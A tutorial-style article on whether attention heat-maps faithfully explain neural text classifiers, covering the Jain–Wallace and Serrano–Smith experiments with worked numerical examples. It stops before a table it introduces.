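# Attention Weights as Explanations of Text Classifiers, and Keyword Importance Across a Corpus

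## What does an attention heat-map show, and what would make it an explanation?

A text classifier is a program that labels documents. For example, it might mark film reviews as positive or negative, or pick out the hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. Neural networks do this well, but they compute the label from the words through a long series of multiplications with learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a document got its label just by looking at those numbers.

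Many of these networks contain a component called attention, which gives each word in the text a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Researchers often shade each word according to its weight and present the resulting heat-map as the explanation of the label. In 2019 several groups began to test whether heat-maps do explain the label, and they reached different conclusions.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) devised attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole source sentence as one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. The new network kept a separate vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a greyscale grid, with English words on one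 axis and French words on the other, and took the bright cells to show which source words mattered for each translated word. A bilingual reader can check such a grid and see, for example, that the network correctly aligned "zone" with "Area". A classifier produces only a label, so there is no second text to check the weights against.

### From the words to the label

Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate has mostly concerned one simple kind of classifier, with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the parts of this classifier in *Attention is not Explanation*.

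The first step replaces each word with a vector from a learned table, so "waste" starts with the same vector in every document. An encoder then turns the sequence of word vectors into hidden states, one $h_t$ for each position $t$. The encoder in these experiments is usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards, carrying a memory from word to word. Its hidden state at "waste" therefore depends on the words before and after as well as on "waste" itself.

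Attention comes next, and begins by giving each hidden state a score. In the additive form, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, the score is

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $v$ are learned in training, and tanh maps each entry of its input to a value between −1 and 1. $Q$ is the query, a vector that represents what the network has to find in the text. In question answering, it represents the question. A classifier with a single text has no question, so its designers either make $Q$ a learned vector that is the same for every text or drop the term. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, compare their learned vector to a fixed query, "what is the informative word".

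A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Suppose that the whole document is "what a waste" and that the scores are 0.5, 0 and 2.5.

| Word | Score $e_t$ | $\exp(e_t)$ | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| waste | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.82 |

The exponentials add up to 14.83, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The weights depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. Because of the exponential, "waste" gets more than seven times the weight of "what" by scoring only 2 points higher.

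The network then averages the hidden states, each in proportion to its weight, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ is another set of learned numbers and, where there are two labels, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For film reviews, values near 0 mean negative and values near 1 mean positive. Real hidden states have many entries (100 in the classifier of Yang and colleagues), but this example uses one each to keep the arithmetic simple. Let the three hidden states be −1, 0 and −5.5, and let $\theta$ be 1. The weighted average is 0.11 × (−1) + 0.07 × 0 + 0.82 × (−5.5), or about −4.6, and the logistic function turns that into 0.01, which is firmly negative.

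### What a reader sees, and infers

A heat-map of this toy document would show "waste" dark and the other two words pale. Jain and Wallace print a real heat-map much like it, for a film review whose writer wonders whether to leave the cinema or go to sleep and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model outputs 0.01, a negative verdict, and the heat-map highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the verdict.

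That conclusion joins two claims. The first is that the average $h_\alpha$ draws mostly on the hidden state at "waste", which is true by construction. The second is that the word "waste" is why the label came out negative, which the formulas don't guarantee. Bastings and Filippova point out that attention weights belong to one point in the computation, and the hidden states at that point may already contain information from other words. The weights also have no sign, so the shading doesn't show whether a dark word is evidence for or against the predicted label.

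The early case for treating attention weights as explanations rested on how sensible the heat-maps looked. Yang and colleagues built a classifier with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. They shaded each word by its own weight times the square root of its sentence's weight, so that strong words in weak sentences stayed visible. On restaurant reviews, the dark words included "delicious" and "terrible", while "pasta" and "cocktails" stayed pale. They also plotted the weights of the word "good" across a test set. These clustered near the bottom of the scale in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights of "bad" fell, so the weights respond to context. But neither display shows what happens to the label when a dark word or its weight is changed.

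Confidence in attention also spread further than early claims about it justified. Jain and Wallace sum up the common view with a sentence from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". But the original sentence goes on to limit the claim to "at least" those tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization, and classifying a film review is not one of them.

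A heat-map with one shade per word also assumes a single attention layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent encoder and uses attention to mix information between words. In each layer, every position has its own query and takes a weighted average over all positions in the layer below, which is called self-attention. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned parameters. The original encoder had 6 layers of 8 heads, so a document of 100 words has 6 × 8 × 100 × 100 = 480,000 attention weights, compared with 100 in the simple classifier. Making a heat-map requires selecting from these weights or combining them. The peculiar patterns later found in transformer attention are a separate difficulty.

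### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately represent what drove the model's prediction. A heat-map can have one of these properties without the other.

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier even when it seems implausible to readers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which labelled 94% of held-out test posts correctly. The explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words, though they have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could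 easily have learned to rely on it. The explanation was therefore probably faithful, and a list of theological terms would have pleased readers more but misled them about how the classifier made its prediction.

The opposite failure worries Jacovi and Goldberg most. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. Their advice for research follows from this: do not ask people to rate whether an explanation is faithful. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report whether it sounds right. By this standard the restaurant reviews of Yang and colleagues are evidence that attention weights are plausible, and leave open whether they are faithful. (Which of the two properties a defence of attention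 needs later became a dispute of its own.)

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more. These claims can be tested by erasing words. If the heat-map is faithful, erasing the words it ranks highest should change the prediction, while erasing those it ranks lowest should not. A change in the predicted label after an erasure is called a *decision flip*. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always be wrong on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kinds of input.

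*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both definitions and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of it, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

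### The usual yardsticks

Nobody can observe importance directly, so most experiments compare attention weights with the scores from an *attribution method*, a procedure that scores each input word by its importance to one prediction. Four such methods recur across these experiments.

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every word. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity and distinguish it from the word's actual contribution, which one can estimate by multiplying the gradient by the word's vector.

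**Leave-one-out** involves deleting one word, running the classifier again, and recording how much the output changes. In the toy example, deleting "waste" while keeping the other scores and hidden states fixed raises the output from 0.01 to about 0.35. This is a large effect, but it doesn't change the decision if the boundary is at 0.5. With a real encoder, the deletion would also change the remaining hidden states, and the altered text may be so unlike the training data that the output changes for that reason alone.

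Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find the problem with the newsgroup classifier. LIME makes many copies of a document with random words removed, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces **SHAP**, which scores each word using the Shapley value from game theory. The method reveals the words to the model one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. It averages these changes over all possible orders, because a word's effect can depend on which words have already been revealed. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a base value, which is the expected output when none of the words are known. In practice,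 there are too many combinations to compute, so the scores are approximated.

All four measures are limited. Jain and Wallace, who use the first two, concede that these cannot by themselves account for a neural model's behaviour. But each measure has a known meaning, so a disagreement with attention is at least informative.

### One document or a whole corpus

A heat-map is a *local* explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction about one document. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Attention Explanation?* that researchers have used attention mainly for local explanations. Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier also wants to know which words generally lead it to predict "negative". A *corpus-level* explanation shows which words matter for each predicted label across many documents.

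Neither kind of importance can substitute for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features with global importance may not matter in a particular case, and the reverse. Li and colleagues computed erasure scores by deleting a word from every test sentence that contained it and averaging the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews, "best" scored 4.916, so the model relied on it heavily across the corpus. But in one negative review, the writer called lowering one's expectations the best way to enjoy the film. The score there was −0.80, meaning that the model recognised the review as negative better without "best".

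An average of this kind still doesn't show which label a word supports. "Worst" scored 7.739 on the same scale as "best" because the score measures how much a word helps towards the correct answer, whichever answer that is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, instead estimate the importance of keywords for each predicted label across a training corpus. They start from the same attention weights used to shade a single heat-map, so their keywords could share any faults it has.

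## Can very different heat-maps go with the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace made a second heat-map for the film review whose first heat-map highlights "waste". They left the trained classifier and its hidden states unchanged, but replaced the attention weights for this one review with others that fall mainly on "was". The output stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heat-map would conclude that "was" led to the negative prediction, and Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for it.

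Jain and Wallace expected the weights in a faithful heat-map to correlate with other measures of importance, and they expected different weights to produce a different prediction. They tested the first expectation with one experiment and the second with two. They ran all three experiments on seven two-label classification datasets, as well as on question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Their main classifier used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) encoder and additive attention. Results were comparable when they instead computed attention scores by multiplying each hidden state with the query.

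### Why the output can stay the same

With two labels, the attention weights affect the output only through a single sum. Multiply each hidden state by the output layer's numbers $\theta$ and call the result the contribution of that position, $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$. A contribution above zero pushes the prediction towards the positive label, and one below zero pushes it away. The prediction is then

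$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t c_t\Big)$$

so any two sets of weights that give the same sum also give the same prediction. Suppose that a text has three words, which contribute 2, −1 and 2.

| Attention weights | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.1 − 0.05 + 1.8 = 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.7 | 0.33 |

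The first heat-map would be dark at the first word and the second at the last word, yet the output is the same. As long as the middle word keeps its weight of 0.05, the other two can share the remaining 0.95 in any proportion without changing the output. The output falls only when weight moves to the middle word, as in the last row.

Longer texts leave many more ways to change the weights without changing the prediction. The weights have to add up to 1, and keeping the output fixed adds one more condition, so three weights can still vary in one direction. The average film review in these experiments has 179 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so its weights can vary in 177 directions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) therefore find it unsurprising that alternative weights exist.

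"Was" could contribute as much as "waste" because of its position in the review. It occurs twice, both times before "waste", so the backward pass of the BiLSTM has already processed "waste" when it reaches either "was". The hidden state there may therefore carry much of the same information. If so, the second heat-map marks another position that holds the same evidence, and that evidence has little to do with the word "was" itself.

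### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

The first experiment ranks the words of a document by attention weight and by an attribution method, then measures how well the two rankings agree. Jain and Wallace used two attribution methods.

The first score was the gradient multiplied by the word's vector. They dropped its sign, which makes it comparable with the unsigned attention weights. They also held the attention weights fixed, so the score estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in a word if the word kept the attention shown in the heat-map.

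The second was leave-one-out, with the attention weights computed afresh after each deletion. To measure how far the output moved, they used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all labels:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two labels, the total variation distance is the size of the change in either label's probability. For example, if the probability of "positive" rises from 0.01 to 0.35, that of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.65, and the distance is half of 0.34 + 0.34, or 0.34.

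Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It goes through all pairs of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word of the pair first. With $n$ words and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. For example, if attention ranks four words as "waste", "time", "what", "a" and the gradient ranks them as "waste", "what", "time", "a", the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

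The table gives the mean tau for each classification dataset. Each cell has two values, one for each label in the order shown. The "averaging" column comes from a second classifier with a much simpler encoder.

| Dataset and labels | Mean length (tokens) | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, single sentences: negative / positive | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
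| IMDB, film reviews: negative / positive | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Tweets: no adverse drug reaction / reaction | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups: baseball / hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News: world / business | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Discharge summaries: no diabetes / diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
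| Discharge summaries: acute / chronic anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

With the BiLSTM, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For film reviews tau was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the review with "waste", tau was 0.29. For baseball posts, the mean was 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so in many posts the two rankings probably disagreed on more word pairs than they agreed on.

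The correlation was statistically significant for every discharge summary, but with around 2,000 tokens in a summary, even a weak correlation is significant. On SST, where sentences average 19 tokens, under 60% of the correlations with gradients were significant, although the mean correlation was about the same.

The averaging encoder passes each word's vector through one learned layer and mixes in nothing from the neighbouring words, so the hidden state at "waste" depends on "waste" alone. Its attention weights correlate with gradients at 0.65 to 0.81, higher than the BiLSTM's, and their correlations with leave-one-out are also higher, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the trouble with the BiLSTM comes from computing attention over hidden states that every word may have influenced, and then displaying the weights over the original words. They add that the averaging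 encoder classified about as well as the BiLSTM, though it did much worse at question answering. So for tasks like these seven, choosing a simpler encoder could make attention weights track word importance much more closely, though not perfectly.

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, which is a weakness for long documents. Most words in a discharge summary have nothing to do with diabetes, so their order in either ranking is close to arbitrary, and this lowers tau even if both rankings put the same five words at the top. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but give two reasons to doubt that such noise fully explains the low correlations. First, it should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average (natural language inference was the only exception). Second,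 it should also affect the averaging encoder, which still does well.

Those are good reasons to think that the gap between attention and the attribution methods is real. They don't show how large the gap is for the few darkest words in a heat-map, which matter most because readers look at them and ignore the order of the pale ones. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention and the attribution methods agree only on the top few words. They say the difficulty in measuring this would be deciding how many words to count and comparing two lists that contain different words.

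They also don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance, and they admit that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Other researchers have since used different measures. According to the survey by Bibal and colleagues, Thorne and colleagues (2019) found that LIME explained an attention-based network well where attention did not, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) showed that attention weights are not Shapley values. Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute much else in the paper but call this part convincing.

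### Shuffling the weights

A low correlation shows that attention ranks words differently from other methods, but not whether the prediction depends on which word gets which weight. The second experiment tests this by shuffling the weights.

For each test document, Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states, attention weights and prediction. They then randomly shuffled the weights among the positions, kept the hidden states fixed, and computed the prediction again. If one word had a weight of 0.82, some word still had that weight after the shuffle, though usually a different one. They repeated this 100 times per document and recorded the median total variation distance from the original prediction.

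For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, many documents had a large maximum weight but a small median change. Their heat-maps look the most informative, with one or two dark words that seem to account for the label, yet moving the dark shade to a random word usually hardly changed the prediction.

The median change in output can miss changes of label, as the three-word text shows. Shuffling the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 is equally likely to put the 0.9 on any of the three words. The output stays at 0.86 if the 0.9 lands on the first or third word, but falls to 0.33 and changes the label if it lands on the second. Over 100 shuffles, the median change would almost certainly be 0, even though about a third of the shuffles would flip the decision.

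So the result is weaker than the summary by Bibal and colleagues, who write that shuffling the weights rarely affects the final prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that permuting the attention weights of an ordinary classifier with additive attention lowered its test performance by 3.9 points on AG News (from 95.9), 5.0 points on SST (from 84.2) and 14.1 points on 20 Newsgroups (from 90.9). Most documents keep their label, in line with Jain and Wallace's finding, but a loss of 14 points is substantial. Jain and Wallace also found the weakest correlations with gradients on 20 Newsgroups, so a poor match with gradients does not prove that the classifier could do without its attention weights.

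Later experiments broadly support the finding. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the attention weights of LSTM classifiers on several tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, and also found that the outputs changed little. But the kind of output seems to matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's own plots, it was quite hard to shuffle the weights randomly without changing the output on the question-answering task with CNN news articles. That task requires the model to choose one entity from the article, which constrains the weights more than producing a single number between 0 and 1 does.

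### Searching for the most different heat-map

Shuffling finds alternative heat-maps by chance. In the third experiment, Jain and Wallace instead searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while the prediction stays almost the same. They call such weights *adversarial attention*.

The search needs a measure of how different two sets of weights are. Jain and Wallace used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which builds on a simpler quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

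$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ has little. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $m = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$, and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, m] + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, m]$$

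The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and reaches the maximum when no word has weight in both heat-maps. The maximum is the same for short texts, such as tweets, and long ones, such as discharge summaries. In the three-word text, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) average to (0.475, 0.05, 0.475), and their divergence is 0.46, or two thirds of the maximum.

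For each document, the search looks for $k$ alternative sets of weights at once. Writing $\hat{\alpha}$ for the original weights, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

on the condition that, for every $i$,

$$\mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\ \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})] \le \epsilon$$

The first sum increases with distance from the original heat-map. The second increases with distance between the alternatives, so that the search doesn't return $k$ copies of one solution. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification, so the probability of a label could change by at most one percentage point. For question answering it was 0.05, because small changes add up over a larger set of possible answers. In practice, a standard optimiser adjusted the weights step by step, with a heavy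 penalty for exceeding the tolerance. Jain and Wallace then recorded, for each document, the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

For many documents this figure came close to 0.69, which means the classifier would have given almost the same output if its attention had gone to an almost entirely different set of words. In the examples that Jain and Wallace print from five of the classification datasets, the output changed by between 0.001 and 0.006. Heat-maps with a single very dark word tended to be harder to replace than evenly grey ones, but the trend was weak, and every dataset had documents whose heat-map had a dominant word and could still be replaced by a very different one.

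A fixed tolerance of 0.01 is easier to meet for some predictions than others, because the logistic function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. When the output is 0.5, the weighted sum of contributions can move by only about 0.04 in either direction before the output changes by 0.01. When the output is 0.01, the sum starts at about −4.6 and can rise to −3.9 or fall without limit. The search can therefore cover a much wider range of sums on reviews that the classifier labels with great confidence, such as the one with "waste". Some of the high divergences may be due as much to this confidence as to a loose link between attention and prediction.

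### The diabetes exception

The results fit the usual reading of a heat-map for discharge summaries that the classifier labelled as positive for diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and the adversarial search found only alternatives close to the original weights. The opposite was true of summaries labelled as negative, where the search found alternatives that diverged widely from the original weights, as it did in the other datasets.

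Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes. If one of them is absent, or gets too little attention, the predicted probability drops considerably. The toy text behaves this way if its three words now contribute 6, −1 and −1. When the first word has a weight of 0.9, the weighted sum is 5.3 and the output is above 0.99. If the first word's weight is $x$, the sum is $6x - (1 - x) = 7x - 1$, however the other two words share the rest. To keep the output within 0.01 of its original value, $x$ has to stay above about 0.74, so any acceptable heat-map must be darkest at the first word.

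In a summary without such a word, the contributions might be −1, −1 and −1. The weighted sum is then −1 under every possible set of weights, so the search can distribute attention in any way without changing the prediction. The label here is negative largely because a telling word is missing, and a heat-map can't show this because it shades only the words that are present.

This explanation fits the two tests in which the weights change, but the correlations support it less clearly. Jain and Wallace write that attention agreed better with gradients and leave-one-out where a few precise words indicate the positive class, as in the diabetes summaries and the drug-reaction tweets. For the tweets, the mean correlation with leave-one-out was higher for the positive class, at 0.40 against 0.29. For diabetes it was lower, at 0.38 against 0.44, as was the correlation with gradients. Tau may be a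 poor measure here, since two or three decisive words barely affect a ranking of almost 2,000.

### Whether the second heat-map is a rival explanation

Jain and Wallace argue that if two very different heat-maps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it. They concede that both may instead be partial explanations. In the first toy text, the first and third words both favour the positive label, so a heat-map that is dark at either one points to real evidence. It misleads only readers who assume the pale words are unimportant.

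Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reader wants to know. One of the two words may be enough to check that the classifier had a sensible basis for its prediction, but a reader who wants to know whether the prediction would change without the darkly shaded word also needs to know about the other. Jain and Wallace take the stricter view that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight them all.

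Jain and Wallace also concede that their adversarial search can find weights that the trained attention component would be very unlikely to produce, because the search bypasses that component and sets the weights directly, one document at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this their main objection.

The results are also limited in scope because Jain and Wallace tested only a handful of attention designs, concentrated on recurrent encoders, and did not study translation or other tasks whose output is text. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", without mentioning the encoder. In the body of the paper they are more careful, and call the ability of attention to explain predictions questionable at best, "especially when a complex encoder is used". The results for the averaging encoder fit the more careful claim better.

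## Do the most attended words decide the prediction?

Jain and Wallace moved attention weights between words and checked whether the output changed. Working independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights altogether. If the darkest words in a heat-map are the reason for a label, removing the weights on only a few of them should change the label.

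### Erasing at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith first run a trained classifier and record its label probabilities. They then set the attention weights of some items to zero. The items are whatever the attention layer averages over, which can be words or sentences. They divide the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and run the output layer on the new average. They don't rerun the encoder, so the hidden states stay the same.

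In the toy document "what a waste", erasing "waste" leaves weights of 0.11 and 0.07, which become 0.62 and 0.38 after renormalisation. With hidden states of −1 and 0, the new average is −0.62 and the output is 0.35, as in the leave-one-out example. Without renormalisation, the output would be 0.47 and the average would be −0.11, close to zero mainly because less than a fifth of the total weight was left. Serrano and Smith renormalise to avoid this shrinkage. Such shrinkage never happens in training, so the output layer's response to it might be a poor guide to how the classifier normally behaves.

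Passing this test requires less than explaining the whole model. The test checks only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer. It does not check how well those hidden states still match the words at their positions, so attention could pass and the heat-map could still mislead readers. A failure would be more serious, because the test covers the one step that the weights directly control.

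A little algebra shows what the effect of erasing one item depends on. If $h'_\alpha$ is the average after erasing item $i$, then

$$h'_\alpha - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(h_\alpha - h_i)$$

The fraction grows with the item's attention weight, from 0.12 at a weight of 0.11 to about 4.6 at a weight of 0.82. But it multiplies the difference between the average and the item's own hidden state, so removing a heavily weighted item can have almost no effect if its hidden state is close to the average. A heat-map shows only the weight.

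### Removing one item

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, one for each combination of four datasets, two designs and three encoders. The Yahoo Answers dataset contains questions sorted into ten topics. The other three contain reviews with five possible ratings (Amazon and Yelp) or ten (IMDB). The hierarchical design comes from Yang and colleagues, and the flat design has one attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so the weights they tested apply to sentences in the hierarchical models and to words in the flat ones.

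For each test document, they erased the item with the highest attention weight, restored it, and then erased a different item chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test documents for which each erasure changed the predicted label in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Both erasures | Only the most attended sentence | Only the random sentence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
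| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changed the label, it was 3 to 9 times as often the erasure of the most attended sentence. So attention carries information about importance. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the label. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models average over few sentences. Amazon reviews have 4.3 sentences on average, and erasing the most attended one changed the predicted rating in only about 10% of reviews.

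Serrano and Smith report in their appendix that, in flat models with a recurrent encoder, erasing the most attended word changed the predicted label in 8 to 15% of documents, depending on the dataset. Erasing a random word changed it in about 1% or fewer. The difference is large, but a random word is a weak baseline because most of the hundred or more words in a typical document have tiny weights.

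They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each erasure moved the label probabilities. Erasing the most attended item nearly always moved them further than erasing a random item, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal attention weights. How much further was harder to predict, since the two erasures often had almost the same effect even when the most attended item's weight was 0.4 higher.

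### Removing items until the label changes

A heat-map highlights several words, so Serrano and Smith also tested whole rankings. They erased items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed, and recorded the fraction erased. They compared this fraction with those for three other rankings. If erasing items in another order regularly changes the label sooner, the attention ranking cannot have put the decisive items at the top. Ideally they would have compared attention with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but a document with $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets, far too many to try.

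The alternatives were a random order, an order by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and an order by this gradient multiplied by the attention weight. Jain and Wallace had used gradients with respect to the word vectors instead.

With two labels, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $p(1-p)\,c_t$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label and $c_t$ is the item's contribution, counted as positive if it supports that label. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every item, so the gradient ranks items by $c_t$, and the product of the gradient and the attention weight ranks them by $\alpha_t c_t$. Both rankings reflect whether an item supports the predicted label, which attention weights don't show.

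Suppose that a document has four sentences with attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute −0.5, −0.5, 4 and −0.5. Erasing them in order of attention gives:

| Sentences erased | Weighted sum | Probability of the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| First | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| First and second | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| First, second and third | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The first two erasures make the classifier more certain because the most attended sentences were evidence against its label. The label changes only at the third erasure. The gradient ranks the third sentence first, and erasing that sentence alone brings the probability to 0.38.

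The real classifiers showed a similar pattern. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models with recurrent or convolutional encoders. In ten of them, erasing in gradient order changed the label with fewer erasures than erasing in attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often saved a few more erasures. Attention order still often beat random order.

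The alternatives have an advantage in this test because the gradient estimates how the prediction responds to changes in the attention weights, which is close to what the test measures. Serrano and Smith don't treat either gradient ranking as the true order of importance. They rely only on the fact that smaller sets exist and that the attention ranking often fails to find them.

The rankings also differ substantially among the more attended items, not just among the words with little attention, whose order was a possible explanation for Jain and Wallace's low correlations. When the label changed, the items erased in either gradient-based order had typically held less of the original attention than those erased in attention order, by about 0.25 or more in most models. But in 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the item ranked first by gradient changed the label less often than erasing the most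 attended item, so the gradient's advantage must come mostly from documents that need several erasures.

In many of the models, every ranking took many erasures to change the label. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median fraction of items erased was 1 or very close to it, so at least half of the documents kept their label until nearly every item was gone. These figures exclude documents whose label stayed the same even when Serrano and Smith replaced the average with a vector of zeros. In a flat model, changing the label can mean erasing hundreds of words, which a person could hardly take in as an explanation even if no smaller set would change the label.

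### Recurrent, convolutional and no encoder

The three models differ in how far information can travel between words before the attention layer. A recurrent encoder can carry it across the whole text, while the convolutional encoder combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side. The flat model has no encoder, so each word keeps its own vector.

The flat convolutional models changed their label after far fewer erasures than the flat recurrent ones, and the models without an encoder needed fewer still. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so the classifier can lose most of those states and keep its label. In the hierarchical models, the difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller, probably because a few neighbouring sentences make up much of a document.

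However, a simpler encoder doesn't necessarily make the most attended word a better guide. The next table, from their appendix, covers the flat models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of documents whose label changed when they erased the most attended word. The second is the same percentage for the word with the highest product of gradient and attention.

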